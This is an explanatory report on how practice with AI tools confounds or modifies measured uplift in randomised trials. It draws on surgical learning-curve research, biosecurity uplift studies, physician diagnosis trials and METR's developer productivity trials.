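# Tool practice and AI uplift: designing trials that tell the two apart

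## What an uplift trial measures and where practice enters

An AI uplift trial measures how much better or worse people do a task with an AI system than without it. Researchers give the AI system to a random half of the participants, set everyone the same task and compare the results. AI companies and governments use these trials when judging whether a model could help someone with little training do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Because nobody can run the trial on the harmful act itself, participants work on proxy tasks, which are harmless but need the same skills.

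"Uplift" means how much access to an AI system changes human performance on a task, compared with a stated alternative such as internet search. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word because it suggests improvement. Here, uplift can be zero or negative.

People get better at using tools with practice, which makes uplift hard to measure. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift trials. One, at an AI company, expected a complete newcomer to generative AI to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. If so, two equally careful teams can test the same model and report different uplifts because one recruited beginners and the other habitual users. Surgical researchers have long had the same problem, since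 the results of an operation depend on how often the surgeon has done it.

### The two-arm trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe one large trial in full in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no hands-on laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups, or arms. The 76 people in the control arm could use search engines, videos, online textbooks and discussion forums (to read, not to post), but filters blocked every AI tool. The 77 in the AI arm could use all of that plus the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked alone on five proxy tasks in a real laboratory, in four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

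The trial therefore compared AI plus the internet with the internet alone. The same performance in the AI arm would have given a different uplift if the control arm had used a human tutor or last year's chatbot. Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers who described some control arms with only basic search and others with human experts available.

Random assignment puts talented and motivated people in both arms in roughly equal proportions, so a difference in results larger than luck would produce must come from access to the AI. Each task had a written standard that a participant either met or missed. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm they came from, but the participants knew whether they had a chatbot. The main analysis included everyone assigned to an arm, even those who dropped out, so the result is the effect of being offered the AI, regardless of how much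 each person used it.

Researchers usually report uplift both as the difference between the two arms' success rates and as a risk ratio, which is one rate divided by the other. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI arm and 55.3% of the control arm succeeded. The difference is 13.6 percentage points (before rounding), meaning that for every hundred people with AI access, 13 or 14 more succeeded than would have without it. The risk ratio is 1.25, so success was a quarter more common in the AI arm. On a measurement task, success was rare in both arms, at about 10.4% with AI and 6.6% without, a difference of 3.8 points and a risk ratio of 1.58. The measurement task therefore shows less uplift than cell culture in points but more as a ratio. Someone who wants to know how many more people could do a dangerous thing needs the difference in points. A ratio reported without the control arm's rate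 can make a tiny change look alarming.

The main outcome in Hong and colleagues' trial was completing all three core tasks, which 4 people did with AI and 5 without. The difference is −1.4 percentage points and the risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval is compatible with AI access cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. With only nine successes in all, the lack of a significant difference is very weak evidence that AI access has no effect.

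A third measure is the odds ratio, which readers can mistake for a risk ratio. The odds are successes divided by failures. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biology problems that people solve at a computer, found that AI access raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Its summary describes them as 4.16 times more accurate and gives an odds-ratio interval, but the risk ratio is about 3.4 (17 divided by 5). Comparing the 4.16 with a risk ratio from another trial would mix two different quantities, whether or not practice affected the results.

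### The learning curve

A learning curve is the path of performance with practice. The usual description, which Corrigan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Surgical trial design for incorporating the effects of learning*, take from earlier work by Cook, Ramsay and Fayers, has three features: the level at which a person starts, the rate at which the person improves, and the plateau at which performance settles. A simple equation with those features is

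P(t) = A − (A − S)e^(−t/τ)

P(t) is the success rate after t hours of practice, S is the starting level and A is the plateau. A smaller value of the constant τ (tau) means faster learning. At zero hours the exponential term equals 1, so P equals S. As t grows, the term shrinks towards zero and P approaches A. Every τ hours of practice closes about 63% of the remaining gap between P and A.

On an exponential learning curve, people gain a constant share of what they have left to gain in each period. *Playing off the curve*, a study of chess skill, illustrates this with players who each year gain about 20% of the rating points they have still to gain. Someone on the way from 1,000 points to 1,500 gains 100 in the first year and 80 in the second. Under the main alternative, the power function, the share falls with practice.

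In a hypothetical trial, 10% of people succeed at the task without AI, and practice with the AI doesn't change that rate. With AI, the success rate starts at 10% and levels off at 30% with practice, and τ is 20 hours.

| Hours of practice with the AI | Success with AI | Success without AI | Uplift in points | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10% | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 13.6% | 10% | 3.6 | 1.4 |
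| 20 | 22.6% | 10% | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 29.0% | 10% | 19.0 | 2.9 |

The model, the task and the control arm are the same in every row. A team that gave its participants an afternoon with the tool would report an uplift of 3.6 points, and a team that recruited people with 60 hours of practice would report 19.0. Their published conclusions would probably differ even more than these figures. With 75 people in each arm, both teams should expect seven or eight successes without AI. The first should expect ten with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and the second about 22. A team that scored many small tasks spread evenly over the first 60 hours would report the average uplift over that period, 13.7 points, which is too high for participants at the start and too low for them at the end.

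There is modest evidence, from three surgeons, that real people follow this equation. In *Assessment of learning curves in complex surgical interventions*, Papachristofi, Jenkins and Sharples (2016) fitted several curves to the surgeons' records as they learned a difficult operation on the arteries of the lungs. The exponential and power curves fitted about equally well. But for two of the surgeons, the power curve implied a long-run death rate too close to zero to be credible, while the exponential gave rates in or near the range that experts expected.

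In the same records, one surgeon's results settled after about 150 operations and another's by about the 25th, so the number of cases (or hours) does not determine where a person is on the learning curve. The third surgeon lost some skill during a break, and the equation has no term for forgetting. Learning curves also differ by measure. *Investigating the presence of surgical learning in the Timing of Primary Surgery* reports that, in a trial of cleft palate repair, the two surgeons new to the technique got faster until about their 30th operation, but the rate of a common complication stayed flat. Someone learning to use an AI system could likewise get faster without succeeding more often.

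### Learning the tool and learning the task

People who spend eight weeks in a laboratory with a chatbot learn both the laboratory work and how to use the chatbot. Tool proficiency is skill in getting useful work out of a given tool, as distinct from knowledge of the task's subject. With a chatbot, it includes knowing how much context to give, when to upload a photograph, and when to stop asking and look elsewhere.

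A control arm partly separates the effect of practice from the effect of the AI. Suppose that in the invented trial, experience of the task itself adds 8 points to everyone's success rate. After 60 hours, the control arm succeeds 18% of the time and the AI arm 37%, so the uplift is still 19 points. Without a control arm, researchers would see participants improve from 10% to 37% and attribute all 27 points to the AI.

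The sum works only if task learning adds the same amount in both arms, and it may not. An AI system that explains things well could teach the task faster than search does, and that extra learning is a real part of the uplift. Knowing the task also helps people use the tool, because they need some knowledge to notice wrong answers. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), a study of data analysis with AI help, found that when people had ample time, technical experience predicted success, while self-reported familiarity with language models was not enough. Self-reports are a crude measure of proficiency, so this is weak evidence that tool skill doesn't matter. It is better evidence that trial designers cannot assume people who use chatbots a lot use them well.

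The tool can also improve during a trial. *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis* (Cook, 2009), a paper on surgical trials, separates a community or technology curve, which tracks refinement of the procedure, from each surgeon's personal learning curve. Surgeons can often wait for a procedure to settle before they start a trial, but AI tools keep changing while a trial runs. Hong and colleagues' participants gained access to two newly released models during the eight weeks. If the AI arm pulls ahead late in such a trial, the cause may be better users or better models. In the equation, practice moves a person along the curve to a later t, while a new model replaces the curve, perhaps with one that has a higher plateau, or a shorter τ if the model takes less skill to use.

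### When practice confounds and when it modifies

A confounder makes a comparison misleading because it is linked to both the treatment and the outcome. An effect modifier changes the size of the treatment's effect without biasing a randomised comparison. Practice can be either, depending on which groups are compared.

Differences in practice confound comparisons between studies. Suppose a developer releases a better model that raises the plateau in the invented example from 30% to 40%, with the same starting level and the same τ. One team tests the new model on people with 4 hours of practice and finds an uplift of 5.4 points. An earlier team had tested the old model on people with 60 hours and found 19.0. Together, the results suggest that the new model is much less dangerous, even though it gives more uplift at equal practice. Each trial is sound, but the comparison fails because practice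 differs along with the model. Repeating a study later with the same people does not solve the problem, because they will be more familiar with the tools after six months, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out.

Practice also confounds comparisons of people who chose to use AI with people who did not. Early adopters tend to be more skilled or motivated to begin with, which inflates the apparent effect, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. They have also had more time to practice with the tool. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how non-adopters would perform if given the tool tomorrow.

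Chance can introduce confounding into a randomised trial. Suppose a trial has 150 participants, half with 4 hours of practice and half with 60. An even split would give an expected uplift of 11.3 points. If the draw puts 45 of the 75 more practised people into the AI arm, the expected figure rises to 12.9, and the extra 1.6 points come from the imbalance rather than the AI. The error is as likely to go the other way, so the method of assignment is unbiased even though this one trial is off. An imbalance of that proportion is rare with 150 people and common with 30. Researchers can also create an imbalance by giving tool training only to the AI arm, so that the difference between the arms reflects both the AI and the training. Hong and colleagues avoided that by giving everyone the same four hours of training before the random draw.

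When the arms are balanced, practice is only an effect modifier. The 3.6-point and 19.0-point effects are both correct, but for different groups. A trial that mixes the groups reports the average treatment effect (ATE), here 11.3 points, which is not the effect for either group. The effect at a given level of practice is a conditional average treatment effect (CATE). Careful randomisation does not convert one of these effects into another.

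### Years of search and hours of AI

Differences in practice can also distort a trial that is well randomised. Most adults have used search engines for years, but many participants in an uplift trial may have only hours of serious work with the AI system behind them. Both arms then contain practised searchers who are beginners with AI, so any check of the balance between the arms will find no imbalance. Yet the control arm is using a tool it has mastered while the AI arm is still learning its tool. Surgeons call the resulting distortion differential expertise bias.

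How far this lowers the measured uplift depends on what the AI arm can use when the chatbot doesn't help. The invented example assumed that a beginner with AI does no worse than the control arm, which is reasonable if people can drop an unhelpful chatbot and return to searching. But time spent on the chatbot leaves less time for searching. If this lowers the AI arm's starting level from 10% to 7%, the uplift is negative for the first 2.8 hours of practice, and after 4 hours it is 1.2 points instead of 3.6. The plateau is unchanged, and after 60 hours the uplift is still nearly 19 points.

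The imbalance could also run the other way. A participant who now takes every question to a chatbot might be assigned to a control arm with AI blocked, and would have to work with search tools they have half forgotten how to use. Such participants would succeed less often without AI than practised searchers do, so the uplift would look larger for a reason unrelated to what the AI can do.

Whether any of this is an error depends on the question. The lopsided trial accurately estimates what happens when people like the participants, with the habits they have, get the AI today. It is a poor estimate of how AI compares with search when people are good at both, and a worse one of what a determined person could do after a few months of practice. Hong and colleagues concede that their trial may understate what more proficient novices could achieve.

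## Choosing the user the estimate should describe

A trial's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, including for whom and under what conditions. "The uplift from this model" is too vague to be an estimand because it doesn't specify who is using the model or how practised they are. If the designers don't specify this in advance, the estimate will describe whoever happens to sign up.

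### How the mix of users changes the average

Corrigan and colleagues illustrate why this choice matters by comparing a new operation, Procedure B, with an established one, Procedure A. Surgeons who have never done B get worse results with it than with A, those with moderate experience do equally well with either, and very experienced surgeons do better with B. Even with that relation held fixed, the ATE depends on who would treat most patients. It favours A if beginners would, shows no difference if moderately experienced surgeons would, and favours B if experts would. Three sound trials could therefore give different results even if each kind of surgeon performed the same way in all three.

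The arithmetic behind this is a weighted average:

ATE = Σ τ(x)f(x)

Here x is a level of proficiency, f(x) is the share of users at that level, and τ(x) is the CATE at that level. The sum runs over every level. (This τ is the usual symbol for a treatment effect and has nothing to do with the time constant of the learning curve.)

Suppose access to an AI system raises the success rate by 0 percentage points for unpractised users, 8 for moderately practised users and 20 for practised users.

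| Unpractised / moderate / practised | Calculation | ATE in points |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.1 × 20 | 3.6 |
| 20% / 50% / 30% | 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 20 | 10.0 |
| 10% / 20% / 70% | 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.7 × 20 | 15.6 |

The averages differ by a factor of more than four, even though the AI system is the same in every row. They are all positive because nobody in the example does worse with AI. If unpractised users instead lost 8 points, the first mix would average −2.0 and the third 14.8, so trials with these two mixes would disagree about whether the AI helps or hinders people.

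A pilot trial of a tissue glue in neck surgery gives tentative evidence of such reversals. In *Determining the Effectiveness of Fibrin Sealants in Reducing Complications in Patients*, the glue appeared to improve a complications score and wound drainage when established users applied it, and to worsen both when learners did. The researchers ran this analysis after the fact on a small sample, so it is a reason to plan for learning effects in a larger trial, but it does not reliably show how large they are.

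### Practised users, typical users or each level separately

Surgical researchers have mostly chosen between two designs. An experts-only trial admits surgeons whose learning curves have plateaued, often by requiring a minimum number of past operations. A pragmatic trial admits a range of surgeons meant to represent everyday practice. Corrigan and colleagues argue that neither gives policymakers what they need, and propose designing trials to estimate the CATE.

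An experts-only uplift trial would admit only people who are already good at using AI, whatever they know about the subject. The effect then varies little between participants and doesn't drift as they practise during the trial. In surgery, the objection to this design is that most patients don't get an expert, so a health service that adopted Procedure B because experts do well with it could harm most of the people treated. Likewise, in the first mix above, a trial of practised users would report an uplift of 20 points even though 70% of users gain nothing.

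That error matters less when the question is how much danger a model could pose, because overstating the effect leads to too much caution. A low result among practised users is also informative about everyone else. If practice never reduces the benefit of AI, and the groups are otherwise alike, people with less practice should gain no more than the practised group did. A low result among beginners gives no such reassurance about practised users. (In either case the trial must be large enough for a low result to mean something.)

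The pragmatic design estimates how much difference the AI makes across the people who actually use it, which is a more natural question. An economist estimating the effect of AI on office work this year would want that figure. But Corrigan and colleagues point out that a single average encourages a single policy for everyone, and that the mix of experience is out of date by the time the trial ends. Surgeons gain experience with every operation, and adoption brings in new beginners. Users of a new AI system could similarly shift from the first mix in the table to the third within a few years, raising the ATE from 3.6 to 15.6 points without any change to the model.

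A trial aimed at the CATE reports the effects of 0, 8 and 20 points separately. If the mix of users later changes, the new shares can go into the formula without running the trial again. Policies can also differ by level. For example, a hospital might let only experienced surgeons perform Procedure B, or have an expert supervise the others.

The main drawback is imprecision. Suppose 150 people join a trial in the proportions of the first mix, and practised users succeed 10% of the time without AI and 30% with it. Only about 15 participants would be practised, seven or eight per arm, so the 95% margin of error on their 20-point effect would be roughly 39 points. Recruiting equal numbers at each level would reduce it to about 21 points, and admitting only practised users would reduce it to about 12. Corrigan and colleagues therefore recommend recruiting people at chosen levels of experience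 and randomising within each level to keep the arms balanced. They also suggest measuring experience on a continuous scale instead of in categories, and stating beforehand whether the effect should rise or fall with experience. In 2023 they knew of no established surgical trial design for this purpose.

Surgeons of different experience treat different patients, so the CATE does not show what would happen if a given patient went to a more experienced surgeon. Similarly, practised AI users, like early adopters, probably differ from other people in more than practice, so the 20-point effect among them does not reliably predict how much unpractised users would gain after training. To estimate that gain, researchers would have to randomise both the training and the tool in a factorial design.

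### What people who run uplift trials report

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, May 2026 version), an interview study, reports how practitioners see these choices. The team looked for experts by searching published uplift studies, then followed up interviewees' suggestions. They approached 53 experts and interviewed 16, for 30 to 70 minutes each, in July and August 2025. Two researchers independently coded each transcript for recurring themes. The interviewees discussed 16 studies with a median of 110 participants, and seven of the studies dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, and 14 were at American institutions. Interviews like these can identify the problems trial teams run into, but not measure how much each one changes the results.

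Interviewees emphasised tool proficiency, which Paskov and colleagues call AI literacy. They said that results depend heavily on how people write prompts, interpret the answers and combine the AI with other tools. Paskov and colleagues point out that a trial with equally skilled arms still estimates the wrong thing if its participants are more or less skilled than the people the decision concerns. They class AI literacy as a problem that earlier kinds of trial also faced, but whose standard remedies are inadequate in studies of language models.

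The interviewees' remedies included screening people for proficiency, giving everyone introductory training, randomising within levels of prior experience and adjusting for skill in the analysis. Screening and training change which users the estimate describes, while randomising within levels and adjusting for skill make the comparison fairer without changing the group.

One interviewee at an independent research institution complained that people often conflate two questions. A study may measure how well people use AI for a task now, but in a safety context, people often want to know what would happen if a company launched the model and users became much better at working with AI over the next few years. In the example above, the answer might be 3.6 points now and 15.6 later.

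A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, needs an estimate for later users before the release because it can't take the weights back. The estimate matters less for a company that runs the model on its own servers, since it can tighten its safeguards as users improve. Reweighting the CATE gives a rough estimate, but it assumes that people who become practised later will gain as much as those who are practised today, and that nobody builds better software around the model in the meantime. As developers build AI into everyday tools, a control arm that was realistic at launch may also no longer match how anyone works three years later.

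### Four possible attackers

A pragmatic trial in surgery can recruit the people it should represent, but an uplift trial cannot recruit would-be attackers. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees used students, professionals and subject experts as stand-ins, who differ from real attackers in motives and constraints. Nobody knows how proficiency is distributed among attackers, so a trial cannot match its participants to that distribution, f(x). The practical alternative is to pick a type of attacker, recruit people with similar skills, and limit the conclusions to that type.

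The estimate usually describes novices as they are today, and companies' safety frameworks encourage this. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concerns meaningful help to "novice" actors in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI cannot deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. The nearest threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers significant help to individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Both definitions specify what the user knows about science but not how well the user works with AI. Two companies could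 therefore test equally educated people, one group new to chatbots and the other using them daily, and reach opposite conclusions under the same threshold.

An estimate for today's novice can inform a decision about the period just after a release. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small pre-launch trial of whether the Beam model gave a novice more help than Kimi K3, another AI model, in planning a biological attack. Beam's developers used the results as one input in assessing the added risk of releasing it. They chose a novice attacker partly because that would convince the broadest set of stakeholders. If it were precise enough, a result from such a trial would help show whether the release immediately gives beginners new help, but it would not cover the same beginners after a year of daily use.

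An estimate for novices who have had months to practise is better suited to decisions that are hard to reverse, such as publishing weights or setting the level of protection for as long as a model is in use. A determined attacker has good reason to learn the tool first. Researchers can't just substitute people who already use AI heavily, because they may differ from novices in other ways. Instead, researchers need to train novices, or give them enough time to learn, before measuring uplift. The resulting estimate describes few people at the time of release, and a critic could reasonably say that it exaggerates the present danger.

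A trained specialist already has the subject knowledge and needs help with particular gaps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) expects specialists to gain mostly in speed, breadth and troubleshooting, and experts in neighbouring fields to use AI to cross into unfamiliar ones. It also treats insiders as a distinct risk because they can get around identity and authorisation checks. An estimate for specialists is therefore relevant to deciding who should receive fuller access. Anthropic's policy, for example, lets it exempt trusted users from the classifiers that guard its models against misuse. Knowing what novices can do with an unrestricted model would help little in deciding how carefully to vet a virologist who applies for an exemption.

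Small teams can divide the work, so only one member needs to be good with AI. If 10% of people are practised users, about 34% of randomly assembled teams of four contain at least one, and if 30% are, about 76% do. Real groups pick their members, so the proportion could be higher. A trial of individuals will miss this effect of teamwork. A trial of teams must randomise whole teams, so it needs many more participants for the same number of comparisons.

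Team estimates can inform decisions about stronger security, including protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic's higher threshold describes a well-resourced team that could use a model in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists to develop a novel weapon. One example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top universities. Once a model reaches that threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could bypass a model's safeguards reliably or cause catastrophic harm with stolen weights.

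In September 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. The evidence about the higher threshold came from few people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that the evaluations relying on human judgement may have involved fewer than ten experts, with three giving feedback on chemical weapons. With so few experts, one or two unusually good or bad AI users could change the result.

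### Whether to study novices at all

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, argue in detail for studying people with a little training. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Their biology participants had to have passed at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the field. They reason that people with no technical education can't act on a model's guidance and face barriers at every later stage, so giving them AI adds little risk. This is plausible for someone who uses AI for a few hours, but less so for someone with months to spend, who could use it to learn the basics and reach the level of knowledge required of participants.

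Gupta and colleagues also exclude experts, partly because experts could plan an attack without AI and including them would inflate the measured effect. But in a randomised trial, including experts is more likely to shrink the effect, because they end up in both arms and raise both success rates, leaving less room for improvement. Their other, better reason is that most company frameworks focus on whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat, which can't be determined from experts' results.

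Trials that rely on novices may be testing the last group to benefit from a model. People who know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer should get dangerous help earlier than beginners do. A company that waits for novices to succeed in a trial could then miss a period when models were already removing obstacles for trained people. Past cases give some reason to worry about this group. A virologist with graduate training ran the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect, and the FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory. But Aum's biological attacks failed despite the virologist's training, and it is unclear how many of the group's problems better advice would have solved.

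One reason to study novices is that there are far more of them. Suppose a country has 100 million novices and 100,000 specialists, and the same tiny fraction of each group wants to cause mass harm. If AI adds 10 percentage points to a specialist's chance of success, it needs to add only 0.01 points to a novice's chance to produce as many extra successes. A trial of 150 people can't detect an effect of one in 10,000, so finding nothing among novices wouldn't rule out an effect of that size. The disagreement over which group to study then depends on whether the true effect for novices is tiny or zero and whether the two groups are equally likely to want to do harm, neither of which uplift trials measure.

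Forecasters treat novice results as relevant to overall risk, but only loosely. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people with strong forecasting records or expertise in biosecurity or virology. They asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. In a follow-up survey, they asked respondents to imagine a repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median rose to 0.7%, so the forecast risk slightly more than doubled for a fivefold uplift in the laboratory. These are judgements about a hypothetical result, and the respondents had overestimated how well novices would do in the real trial.

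Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for different user groups and levels of expertise. They suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. This still classifies people by subject knowledge, as does most of the argument over novices and experts. But a virology professor may have barely used a chatbot and a first-year student may have used one daily for three years, so trials that recruit only by education can put beginners with the tool in the "expert" group and practised users in the "novice" group. Gupta and colleagues asked registrants about their experience with language models and tried to balance it across the groups they compared. That makes the comparison fairer, but the result is still an average over whatever mix of experience the volunteers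 had.

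## Estimating the effect of practice from office, software and medical studies

Before recruiting anyone, a trial designer needs a rough idea of how much practice with an AI system improves results and how many hours the improvement takes. Most of the evidence comes from offices, hospitals and software projects, where researchers can study harmless work. In the strongest design, everyone gets the same AI and researchers randomise who gets training. Many more trials randomise access to the AI and record each participant's prior experience, but experienced users may differ from beginners in other ways. Observational studies have the same weakness and no randomised control arm, though they can follow many more people for much longer.

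### Trials that randomise training

Training can persuade people to use an AI system more, or make them better at using it. *Training for Technology* (2026) randomised training in generative AI and tried to separate these two effects. Its estimates suggest that training worked mainly by getting more people to use AI and less by improving the skills of existing users, though the confidence intervals are wide. If that is right, training would have less effect in an uplift trial where everyone in the AI arm uses the AI anyway.

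Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, gave 388 employees of a large retailer the same AI tool and varied how they worked with it. Employees who had to follow a protocol for using the AI jointly in pairs produced far fewer documents, and worse ones, than employees who worked as they liked. Those whose training presented the AI as a thought partner produced better documents, but only at the top of the range. A gain confined to the best performers would barely change the success rate on an easy task, but it could change it a lot on a hard one, such as completing the three core tasks, which only nine of Hong and colleagues' 153 participants did.

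### Physicians with and without AI training

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The paper describes no training in how to use it, and 29 of the 50 had never used it or used it less than once a month. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

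A Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, found a difference of 27.5 points. All its physicians took an AI course before they were randomly assigned to groups. The course lasted 20 hours, according to LUMS, the university whose researchers led the trial. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), required at least 10 hours of training in using the chatbot, writing prompts and evaluating the output.

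| | Goh and colleagues | Pakistani trial |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 50 | 58 who finished, of 60 |
| Dates | November–December 2023 | December 2024–May 2025 |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| AI training | None described | 20 hours, both arms |
| Time for up to six cases | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Score without AI | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
| Score with AI | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| Adjusted difference (95% interval) | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) |
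| AI alone, compared with control arm | 16 points higher | About 39 points higher |

Both Pakistani arms took the course, so the 27.5 points are the effect of AI access among trained physicians. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it is not evidence that the course produced the other 25 points. The two trials also differ in country, model and time allowed, but the biggest difference is in the control arms. Physicians with AI scored similarly in both trials, while those without it were more than 30 points apart. The larger uplift therefore comes mostly from the Pakistani control arm's lower score, perhaps because those physicians had less experience with such cases or the markers were stricter.

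A fairer comparison is the share of the AI's own advantage that physicians gained by using it. In the American trial, GPT-4 alone beat the control arm by 16 points, while physicians with access to it gained 2 points, or an eighth of the possible improvement. Even the top of the confidence interval, 8 points, is half. The Pakistani physicians gained about 70% of the possible improvement with GPT-4o. Training may well explain some of the difference, but physicians who are less sure of their own diagnosis may also accept the AI's more readily, and GPT-4o may need less careful prompting. Goh and colleagues suggested that better prompting could help their physicians, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the trial did not test this.

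Goh and colleagues also recorded experience. Physicians who used the chatbot more than once a month gained 5 points from access, and the rest lost half a point. The 5.5-point difference could reflect practice, but combining the two confidence intervals gives it a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The choice of task could matter as much. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients instead of diagnosing them. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review that compares the two trials, reports that they began in the same month and used the same model, and that access raised scores in the patient management trial by 6.5 points.

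### METR's trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial in software, run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers to work on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one. Everyone therefore worked both with and without AI, so the comparison was not between two groups of people who might differ in ability.

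Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%.

Inexperience could explain the slowdown. The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and METR checked that they could operate it. Only 44% had used it before, though 93% had used chatbots or similar tools. The software engineer Simon Willison argued that the trial mainly showed a steep learning curve, and that developers slowed down while they were learning. He pointed to the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who was faster with AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* put that developer's speed gain at 38%, or about 28% less time.

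That example became much weaker after publication, when a second developer told METR that they had more than 100 hours of Cursor experience before the trial. This developer had been slower with AI, and including both developers changes the estimate for the most practised users from roughly 25% less time with AI to about no difference.

The rest of the data gives little support for a short learning curve. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI made no meaningful difference, and there was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. On the exponential curve introduced earlier, someone with a time constant of 20 hours makes 92% of their eventual gain in 50 hours, so a large gain should have been visible. With a time constant of 300 hours, the figure is only 15%, and the results would look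 flat with so few developers. The trial is therefore evidence against large, quick gains but provides little evidence about slow ones.

Becker and colleagues add that a practised user might look faster with AI partly because their unaided skills have faded. Greater uplift among such people in a trial would then reflect both better work with AI and worse work without it.

### The follow-up and the people who would not work without AI

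In August 2025, METR (2026) started a second trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and they supplied more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

The returning group had gone from slower to faster, which could reflect practice, improvements in the AI over the same months, or any differences between the ten developers who returned and the six who didn't. The trial can't separate these explanations. The gap between returning and new developers doesn't help much either, because the intervals overlap and the groups worked on different kinds of project.

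METR considers its new estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. If AI halves the time for three of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other seven, it saves 15% overall. But if the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial will show no saving.

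Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and people running several AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than the estimates.

The worst loss of data for a learning curve is at the far end, because the keenest users are the most likely to decline to take part. A two-wave survey of developers, *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), is consistent with this. In the second wave, people whose main worry was dependence on the tool reported the largest productivity gains.

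An uplift trial that sets everyone the same tasks avoids the problem of withheld tasks. But it may have more trouble with refusals, because it usually assigns each person to one arm for the whole study. A committed user assigned to the control arm has to give up AI for weeks, rather than for half of their tasks.

### Long-standing users and new ones

Companies that run AI systems have records of far more people than any trial. *Learning curves*, a report in Anthropic's Economic Index series (Anthropic, 2026), compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with more recent users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude itself. The gap fell to about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, and was about 4 points after further adjustment for country, type of use and choice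 of model.

People may get better with use, but selection could produce a gap of that size without any learning. Early adopters may have been more technical from the start, and people who got poor results may have left. Suppose half of new users succeed 70% of the time, the other half succeed 50% of the time, and nobody improves. Newcomers then average 60%. If half of the less successful group gives up within six months, the remaining users average 63.3%. Anthropic's controls adjust for differences in the tasks people bring, but they can't correct for who stayed.

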